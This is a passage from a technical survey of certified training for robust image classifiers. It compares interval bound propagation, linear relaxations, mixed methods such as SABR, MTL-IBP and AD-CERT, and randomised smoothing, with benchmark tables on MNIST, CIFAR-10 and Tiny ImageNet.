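4. Apply cross-entropy to the worst differences and take a gradient step on the weights.

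Suppose the correct class scores at least 2 under every allowed change, and two wrong classes score at most 1 and 1.5. The worst differences are −1 and −0.5, and the certified loss is log(1 + 0.37 + 0.61) = 0.68. Both differences are negative, so no allowed change can cause a mistake.

The bound can be too pessimistic even when the score intervals are exact, because the input change that gives a wrong class its highest score may not be the one that gives the correct class its lowest. Many implementations therefore merge the subtraction of scores into the last linear layer and bound the differences directly.

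### How intervals pass through a network

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that IBP could train large provable networks. IBP stores one interval for each unit. Let c be the centres of the intervals entering a linear layer and r their radii (half their widths). With weights W and constants b, the layer's output intervals have

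$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary forward passes.

For a single linear layer, each output interval is exact. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.2, IBP gives a radius of 0.6, which is the largest drop in score an attacker can cause. Errors appear when later layers combine several units, because the intervals don't record that those units depend on the same pixels.

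A network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1 outputs the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. IBP gives each ReLU the interval from 0 to 1 and adds them, for an upper bound of 2, but the output could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

A linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If the input v of a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

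$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v)\le\frac{u}{u-l}(v-l)$$

In the example this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel in the sum, so the upper bound is exactly 1.

The difference can be large enough to change the training signal. If the margin of a two-class network is 1.5 minus this sum, its true minimum is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is 0.47. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin and an upper bound of 0.97 on the loss, so training tries to correct a misclassification that no allowed perturbation can cause.

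### The tighter alternatives

In a deeper network, a linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with its bounding lines and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear function of the pixels. It inserts the pixel limits only at the end, so terms shared between units can cancel first.

The methods differ mainly in the lower line. Wong and Kolter's 2018 convex relaxation uses a line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l). CROWN, from the same year, uses either zero or v, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. A hybrid called hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for every ReLU whose input can have either sign.

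Each line depends on l and u for its own ReLU, so CROWN repeats the backward substitution for every layer, and its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, gets the limits for the hidden layers from IBP and uses linear bounds only for the final scores, so its computation grows linearly with depth.

### Certified accuracy with each bound

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with each of these bounds. They first measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so a higher number means a tighter bound. The other columns give certified accuracy in percent after training, at ε = 0.3 for the two MNIST-type datasets and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. "Dense" marks a network without convolutions.

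| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, dense | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | Out of memory |

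IBP is the loosest bound but has the highest figure in five of the six columns. Its lead on the dense networks is doubtful because the 74.0 percent on MNIST was the best of ten random seeds, and the average over those seeds, 70.7 percent, is level with CROWN-IBP. On the convolutional MNIST network, IBP's average of 86.1 percent is still higher than the figure for every other bound.

hBox is provably tighter than IBP for every network, so it certifies at least as many inputs on the best possible IBP network as IBP does. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never do worse than training with IBP. It did worse in all six columns, so gradient descent must have found poorer weights.

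Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the same bound that had trained it, so the networks trained with tight bounds may simply have been harder to certify. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, checked a small convolutional network with a complete verifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was 77.2 percent after IBP training and 66.7 percent after CROWN training, a gap that a weak certificate can't explain.

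The paradox is much weaker at small attack sizes. At ε = 0.1, the dense MNIST network reached 92.5 percent with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 89.5 percent with IBP. Balauca and colleagues trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which reached 53.2 percent certified accuracy and 65.4 percent clean accuracy with CROWN, compared with 45.4 and 54.9 percent with IBP. But on their smaller network at the same attack size, IBP was a point ahead. The common claim that IBP trains the best networks is therefore too broad, although it holds well for the large attack sizes the field has concentrated on.

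CROWN-IBP also does better in its published form, which shifts gradually from a mixed bound to pure IBP during training. The results in the table use the mixed bound throughout. With the shift, Jovanović and colleagues measured 30.3 percent on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points above IBP, and 77.9 percent on the dense MNIST network. A tighter bound can apparently help early in training even if it is a poor loss to use at the end.

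### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure of tight bounds to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity to the weights. One unit is enough to produce a discontinuity, as in the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest output is exactly 1.

CROWN gives the exact bound of 1 when w is at most zero, because it uses zero as its lower line. Once w is above zero, it switches to the other line and the bound becomes w, so a tiny increase in w can drop the bound from 1 to almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. IBP is considered the looser method, but it gives the exact bound of 1 throughout. CROWN-IBP has the same kind of jump, and hBox has jumps where a ReLU's input stops changing sign.

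Wong and Kolter's relaxation has no jumps, since its slope u/(u − l) changes continuously. But that slope is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each later layer builds new ratios out of the earlier ones. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly in δ. For Wong and Kolter's relaxation and for CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach

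$$2\cdot 3^{B}M^{B+1}$$

where M is the number of units per layer and B is the number of ReLU-and-linear blocks after the first. With 100 units and B = 1, the limit is 60,000. This is a worst case, but functions of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

The comparison of five bounds fits this explanation only roughly. CROWN-IBP is discontinuous and sensitive, yet it beat Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which is tighter and continuous, in every column. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the degree of sensitivity matters, and CROWN-IBP is less sensitive. They also tried to fix the existing relaxations, but improving one property usually made another worse, and no modified version beat IBP.

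More direct evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately worsened IBP's bounds by widening every interval before a ReLU. In one version the widening was a fixed amount, which keeps the loss continuous. In the others it was smaller but jumped as the bounds changed, which made the bounds tighter but the loss discontinuous. With a widening of up to 1, the continuous version reached 80.0 percent certified accuracy on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 81.8 percent, but the one with the most jumps reached only 57.0 percent, with large differences between runs. Enough discontinuities can therefore outweigh the benefit of a tighter bound, at least in this artificial setting.

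### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sharp local optima in the loss are the obstacle, smoothing them away should let tight bounds outperform interval bounds. Balauca and colleagues average the certified loss over Gaussian noise added to the weights. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original doesn't grow too fast. The noise must be large enough to remove the bad optima without also flattening the good ones.

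This average cannot be computed exactly, so two methods are used to estimate its gradient. PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite weight changes and estimates the gradient from the differences. It needs no backward pass, but it used 256 noisy copies of the network for each estimate. RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages ordinary gradients at two noisy copies and runs up to 40 times faster.

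The table gives certified accuracy in percent for their small network. PGPE training started from a network already trained on PGD attacks.

| Data and ε | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Smoothing moved CROWN ahead of ordinary IBP training by 0.3 and 1.3 points at the two small attack sizes. It closed most of the gap on MNIST at 0.3, but made CROWN slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that jumps and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox. They also point to short training runs and to PGPE's rough gradient estimates, so the poor result at 8/255 doesn't refute the explanation.

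RGS raised the certified accuracy of the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 from 53.2 to 54.9 percent, but most of the lead over IBP came from CROWN itself. It is uncertain whether RGS works by removing jumps, because averaging gradients ignores them. In the one-unit example with w at zero and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5. The gradients on the two sides of the jump are 0 and 1, so RGS would estimate a slope of +0.5 and move the weight in the wrong direction.

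The larger obstacle is the amount of computation CROWN itself requires. RGS only doubles it, but Balauca and colleagues still could not train the seven-layer network that is standard in this field. IBP can train that network, and reached 56.0 percent on it at 2/255, a point more than CROWN with smoothing reached on five layers. A wider five-layer network with smoothing reached 59.3 percent, while MTL-IBP, which mixes attacks and interval bounds, reached 63.2 percent on seven layers.

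### How the loose bound becomes tight

Difficult loss surfaces explain why tight bounds train badly, but not why a bound as loose as IBP trains well. Gowal and colleagues had already observed that a suitable loss and schedule let the network adapt until the IBP bound is tight. To measure this effect, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define "propagation tightness" in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* as the width of the narrowest possible output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact.

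For a network with two linear layers and no ReLU, tightness compares |W₂W₁| with IBP's |W₂||W₁|. Suppose the first layer outputs x and −x. If the second layer subtracts them, the result is 2x and both formulas give a factor of 2, so the tightness is 1. If it adds them, the output is always zero but IBP still gives a factor of 2, so the tightness is 0.

IBP is exact for such a network only if all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, each input's overall effect on each output has a sign, and this condition lets only 19 of these 100 signs be chosen freely. With random initial weights and 500 hidden units, the expected tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is roughly 18 times too wide, and the problem gets exponentially worse with depth.

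Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on the IBP loss raises tightness in linear networks. For ReLU networks, they measured tightness over very small changes around each input. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for one four-layer architecture. COLT, a 2020 method, trains with a tighter relaxation and no interval bounds. Its accuracies are the published ones.

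| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | Not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP training changes the network until the loose bound is nearly exact, which lowers its clean accuracy. If certified accuracy is the goal, this tradeoff is worthwhile at a perturbation radius of 8/255 but not at 2/255, where COLT's certified accuracy is 9 points higher even though its tightness is below 0.01. High tightness is therefore one way to make a network's robustness provable, but robustness doesn't require it.

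Their theory also predicts that IBP benefits more from wider layers than from additional ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks should fit the training data better. Extra width never caused such a drop, but it helped little on test images. Doubling the width of the seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.9 to 56.2 percent at 2/255 and lowered it from 34.2 to 34.0 percent at 8/255.

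### The training schedule and the lost clean accuracy

Because the intervals are so wide at the start, training on the full IBP loss from the first update tends to be unstable. Kaulen and colleagues describe the schedule that Gowal and colleagues introduced to deal with this. The network may first train for some epochs on clean images alone. Then comes a ramp-up, in which ε grows slowly from near zero to its final value while the loss

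$$\kappa\cdot\text{clean loss}+(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{certified loss}$$

shifts from the clean part to the certified part as κ falls from 1 to 0. Stopping at κ = 0.5 keeps more clean accuracy, usually at the expense of certified accuracy.

These schedules can be very long. For CIFAR-10, Jovanović and colleagues used 3,200 epochs, 16 times as many as Rice and colleagues used for PGD training. Of these, 320 were warm-up and 1,600 were ramp-up. An IBP update takes much less computation than a ten-step PGD update, but the longer schedule offsets part of this saving. It often also helps to train with a slightly larger ε than the one used for testing, for instance 10 percent larger.

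Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up in 2021 and improved the results. They scaled the initial weights so that the intervals keep a constant width from layer to layer, and added batch normalisation (layers that rescale their inputs) and regularisation terms. Scaling stops the intervals from exploding, but as Mao and colleagues point out, it doesn't change the ratio between the IBP interval and the best possible one, so training still has to improve that ratio. Many recipes also penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which widen the intervals in the formula for a linear layer.

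Even a well-tuned schedule doesn't prevent the loss of clean accuracy. In the four-layer comparison, IBP was 18 points below PGD training at 2/255 and 27 points below at 8/255. The seven-layer network reached 47.4 percent clean and 34.2 percent certified accuracy at 8/255. The much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues is about 40 points more accurate on clean images, but it has no certificates.

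On MNIST, the sacrifice is small. At ε = 0.1, the seven-layer IBP network classified 98.8 percent of clean digits correctly and had a certified accuracy of 98.1 percent.

A better verifier would certify few additional images on CIFAR-10. On the small network of Balauca and colleagues at 8/255, a complete verifier certified 25.72 percent of images after IBP training, and 25.74 percent were still classified correctly under attack. The verifier had already certified almost every image that the attacks failed to change, so further progress has to come from training a more accurate network. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP try to do this by using adversarial examples to relax the IBP loss.

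## Mixing attacked examples with certified bounds

The strongest recent methods of certified training combine interval bounds with attacked examples, instead of minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss as earlier methods did. After training, a verifier proves robustness on the finished network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this approach raises certified accuracy by about 8 points over IBP training and clean accuracy by about 11. At 8/255, the lead in certified accuracy nearly disappears when all methods get the same tuning.

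### Leaving the proof to a verifier

Pure IBP training produces a network that the interval bounds used in the loss can also prove robust, but the network loses much of its clean accuracy. Stronger verifiers have made part of that drop avoidable.

Complete verifiers usually work by branch and bound. They pick a ReLU whose input can have either sign and treat positive and negative inputs as two cases. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, trace most of the error in a bound to such ReLUs. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, splitting at zero means one ReLU outputs zero in each case, so even interval bounds give the exact maximum of 1. In a real network, every split can double the number of cases, so researchers set a time limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count an image as uncertified when the time runs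 out.

A network only needs bounds tight enough for this search to finish. PGD training doesn't achieve that because its loss doesn't depend on how wide the bounds are, and IBP training tightens them more than the verifier requires. The true worst-case loss lies between the attacked loss and the certified loss, so a mixture can be closer to it than either one. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) call such mixtures unsound because they can fall below the true worst-case loss, but describe them as more effective than strict upper bounds. Since a low training loss therefore doesn't prove robustness, the guarantee comes from verification after training. For an image that passes, that guarantee is as strong as it would be for a network trained on IBP alone.

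### SABR and MTL-IBP

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) in 2023. It applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image instead of to the whole allowed set. One update on one image works as follows.

1. Run PGD to find an attacked image.
2. Draw a box of radius λε around it, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the box sticks out of the allowed set, move its centre inwards until it fits.
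3. Pass the box through the network with IBP to bound the score differences.
4. Apply cross-entropy to the worst differences and update the weights.

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and with λ = 0 it is PGD training. A small box can tighten the IBP bound. For the earlier margin of 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), IBP on the whole interval gives −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. Suppose PGD finds the worst case at x = 1. With λ = 0.1, the box runs from 0.8 to 1, where the second ReLU is always zero, so IBP gives the true minimum of 0.5. This depends on PGD finding the worst point. If PGD stops at a weaker one, the box can miss the worst point and give a loss that is too low.

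On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR loosens the constraint further by multiplying the intervals by a constant below 1 before each ReLU.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced, is simpler. It adds the two losses with fixed weights:

$$\alpha\cdot\text{certified loss}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{attacked loss}$$

The certified loss comes from running IBP on the whole allowed set, and the attacked loss comes from PGD. If the certified loss is 5, the attacked loss is 0.8, and the weight α on the certified loss is 0.1, then the mixed loss is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22. If the true worst-case loss is 2, the mixed loss is not an upper bound on it. The certified part still contributes 0.5 of the 1.22, so narrowing the intervals can noticeably lower the total.

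De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a loss expressive if one parameter can move it continuously from the attacked loss to the certified loss. Another of their expressive losses, Exp-IBP, raises the attacked loss to the power 1 − α and the certified loss to the power α, then multiplies the results. This reduces the influence of a very large certified loss, so Exp-IBP gives 0.96 in the example.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP takes much more computation per update than PGD training. Melis and colleagues count the extra work as equivalent to one forward and backward pass. TAPS, another unsound method, takes far more. It uses interval bounds for the first layers of the network and PGD for the remaining ones, with a separate attack for every class.

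### What remains after equal tuning

Papers on certified training had usually copied their competitors' results from the original publications, even when the verifier and the time limit differed. Mao and colleagues implemented six certified methods in one library, trained the same seven-layer network with each, and tuned each method systematically. They corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. They also found that networks trained with the published settings often overfitted, so they strengthened the penalty on large weights until training and validation accuracy roughly matched.

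Nearly every method then beat its published certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the oldest methods gained the most, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points. At 8/255, the lead fell from 0.5 to 0.1 points, although MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was still 5.8 points higher. The certified networks also made many of the same mistakes.

Kaulen and colleagues object that this comparison still uses one configuration per method, chosen for its certified accuracy. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so one method can look worse than another only because its developers chose a different balance. They compared Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other.

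They searched for the fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. They ran 300 trials per benchmark, 100 with each of three random seeds. The search covered the learning rate, the training schedule, the size of ε during training and each method's mixing parameter. Verifying every trial completely would have taken too long, so the search used quick, incomplete bounds. A complete verifier then checked configurations from the fronts.

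The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The second column of results comes from Mao and colleagues. For the last column, Kaulen and colleagues picked the configuration on each front that compares best with the results in the second.

| Data and ε | Method | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
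| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
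| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

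Only SABR and MTL-IBP remain on the combined front of all four methods at 2/255. SABR is generally better at high clean accuracy, with one configuration reaching 81.96 percent clean and 64.11 percent certified accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. The two methods divide the Tiny ImageNet front in the same way, well ahead of IBP and CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP improved the most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, partly because Kaulen and colleagues did not use loss fusion, a common shortcut that saves computation by bounding the loss directly.

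At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and their results are close. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are best when clean accuracy has priority, but the individual configurations they list don't show this. One IBP configuration has 52.59 percent clean and 35.09 percent certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP configuration in the table beats it on both measures. The certified difference is only 0.2 points, however, so it is safer to conclude that IBP is still competitive at this attack size.

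Their analysis of the settings suggests that IBP had looked weaker before because later papers dropped the clean cross-entropy term from the original loss. IBP works better when this term keeps a larger weight for longer. With the term included, IBP training is also a mixture, but it combines certified bounds with clean examples instead of attacked ones.

All these figures have limits. When the selected configurations were trained again with three seeds, the standard deviations were up to 0.5 points, and some configurations were no longer on the front. The quick bounds used in the search also predict the results of complete verification imperfectly. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33 among configurations on the front, so the search may have missed good configurations. At 8/255 it was at least 0.84 for every method.

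The third limit is that nearly everyone in this field tunes on the test images, including Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiment. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation. The fronts tuned on test data were better everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They infer that published results substantially overstate how well certified training generalises. Having fewer training images could explain part of the gap. Still, tuning on test images favours whichever method its developers tuned the longest.

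### A robust teacher in place of hard labels

AD-CERT (Adversarial Distillation for Certification), the method that Melis and colleagues propose, changes the attacked half of the mixture. Its loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\cdot\text{certified loss}$$

The teacher is a frozen, adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the new network, called the student. The student learns to predict for an attacked image what the teacher predicts for the clean version. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but because the teacher is fixed, training can't reduce the penalty by making the clean prediction less confident.

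Up to a constant, the first term is cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.6 under attack. The gradient with respect to that class's score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, whereas a hard label would give 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With two classes, the first term is lowest when the correct class's score exceeds the other by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, but cross-entropy on a hard label keeps falling as the gap grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the objective smoother and therefore easier to combine with interval bounds.

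With this loss, the seven-layer network reached 79.2 percent clean and 65.1 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 53.7 and 35.8 percent at 8/255. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 0.37 points above the best earlier result for a ReLU network. Over three seeds each on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy averaged 35.8 percent for AD-CERT and 35.1 percent for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.90. AD-CERT's 0.7-point lead is therefore smaller than the standard deviation of the MTL-IBP runs, though AD-CERT's own results vary much less.

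The gain may come more from soft labels than from the teacher's robustness. Certified accuracy was still 35.4 percent with a teacher trained without attacked examples.

Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT improves certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over CC-DIST, an earlier method that makes the student imitate the teacher's internal features. That figure comes from a test at 2/255 in which both methods used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. CC-DIST had a certified accuracy of 59.8 percent in this test but 64.6 percent in its own publication. Under its own settings, CC-DIST is therefore only about half a point behind AD-CERT in certified accuracy, and its clean accuracy is more than 2 points higher.

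AD-CERT still has about half a point more certified accuracy than the configurations from the 300-trial searches at both attack sizes on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 28.2 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for the well-tuned MTL-IBP at nearly the same clean accuracy. So far, tuning has raised certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet more than the teacher has. Melis and colleagues tuned AD-CERT by hand with few trials, so a longer search might improve it too.

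### What a certificate costs

Comparing networks with the same architecture shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for certificates. All the networks in the next table have the same seven layers and were trained on CIFAR-10. The figures for MTL-IBP and the 240-epoch PGD networks come from Mao and colleagues, and the others from Melis and colleagues. All the networks were tested with AutoAttack except MTL-IBP, for which Mao and colleagues used PGD and an attack based on branch and bound, which is slightly stronger on certified networks.

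| ε | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD, 240 epochs | 88.67 | 72.41 | None of 10 images |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71 | 35.93 | None of 10 images |
| 8/255 | PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14 | 42.55 | Not reported |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

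At 2/255, AD-CERT is 9.5 points less accurate than PGD training on clean images and 4 points less accurate under attack, but it is provably robust on 65 percent of the test images. At 8/255, the certified networks appear to match PGD training under attack only when compared with the PGD network trained for 240 epochs. The 30-epoch PGD network is 6.6 points more robust than the 240-epoch one, which suggests that the longer run suffered from robust overfitting. AD-CERT is 22 points less accurate than the 30-epoch network on clean images and 6 points less accurate under attack.

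The certified accuracy of the PGD networks is based on the first ten test images. The verifier could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures are compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to about 25 percent. Han and Kim provide better evidence from 1,000 images at 2/255. For networks trained with adversarial training alone, their verifier certified 36.7 percent of images on a small four-layer network, but only 1.5 and 0.2 percent on two larger ones. A certified accuracy close to zero is therefore plausible for the seven-layer network, but it reflects the network's size as well as its training.

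PGD-style training compares more favourably on the small network. MTL-IBP raised the network's certified accuracy from 36.7 to 57.0 percent and took 183 minutes to train. Han and Kim reached 51.6 percent in 39 minutes without any certified loss, while plain IBP training reached 49.5 percent in 77 minutes. They replaced the ReLUs that contributed most to the error in the bounds with linear functions, which a verifier can handle exactly, and continued adversarial training. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, certification sacrificed almost no robust accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured 93.9 percent certified accuracy for MTL-IBP, and PGD training reached 93.8 percent under AutoAttack with no certificates.

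Verification can take much longer than training. On part of an A100 graphics processor, Melis and colleagues took about 7 hours to train the AD-CERT network for 2/255 and 73 hours to verify it. For 8/255, training took about 4 hours and verification about 10. These times exclude training the teacher.

Kaulen and colleagues used faster H100 processors and averaged 47 seconds per test image for MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, or about 130 hours for all 10,000 images. IBP networks took 7 seconds per image because quick bounds settle most cases. At 8/255, the two methods took 12 and 14 seconds. Only the developer waits this long, since a finished network classifies images as fast as any other of its size.

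The verifier spends most of that time on images it never settles. When Kaulen and colleagues lowered the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the time to verify all the MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. The longer limit raised certified accuracy somewhat but hardly changed which configurations were on the front. They recommend developing networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

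### Certified losses as a defence against attacks

Interval bounds might also help networks that nobody intends to certify. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested this in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) on single-step training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. A bound on the whole allowed set covers errors that a single attack step misses, so the certified part of the loss stays high until training removes them.

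De Palma and colleagues first measured the IBP loss of networks trained on attacks alone. Networks trained with more attack steps had a lower IBP loss. As the attack size grew, the IBP loss rose for networks trained with N-FGSM, the single-step method that adds noise to the image, and fell for networks trained with five or ten PGD steps. They relate this to earlier findings that multi-step training makes a network closer to linear around each image, which also makes interval bounds tighter. The correlation doesn't show that tighter bounds cause robustness, so they controlled the bounds directly.

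When tuned for robustness to attacks, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting in the usual single-step experiments. In some of them, it also matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only single-step attacks. De Palma and colleagues describe these as a limited subset of settings, so Exp-IBP prevents catastrophic overfitting more generally than it matches PGD.

The method did better relative to PGD training on shallower networks and with longer training. On CIFAR-10 at large attack sizes, even networks trained with pure IBP were more robust to attacks than those trained with ten-step PGD. Longer training can weaken the PGD baseline through robust overfitting, as the 240-epoch network in the table shows, so some of the relative improvement may be due to a weaker baseline.

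Computing interval bounds at every update slows single-step training, whose main advantage is speed. De Palma and colleagues therefore designed ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the IBP loss and needs only one additional evaluation of the network. It can also prevent catastrophic overfitting and improve the robustness of single-step training, with much less overhead than Exp-IBP.

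## Guarantees from noise or architecture with an ordinary loss

Certified training puts a bound into the loss, but a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy can also have a guarantee if it predicts by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, or if its layers cannot amplify a change to the input. Voting gives larger guarantees in the L2 norm than constraining the layers does, but every prediction needs hundreds or thousands of passes through the network. Training objectives designed to improve the vote's certificate help far more than TRADES helped adversarial training. But when the allowed changes are small, an ordinary classifier behind a good denoiser does better than classifiers trained with those objectives.

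### The certificate from a majority vote

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that the base classifier predicts most often. Suppose the top class has probability at least $p_A$ under this noise and every other class at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

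$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The other classes together have probability at most $1-p_A$, so we can use that for $p_B$, and the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For pixel values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.5 and a top-class probability of at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the 0–255 scale.

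The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the vote. An attacker's change δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the top class 90 percent of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. After the shift its share of correct votes is

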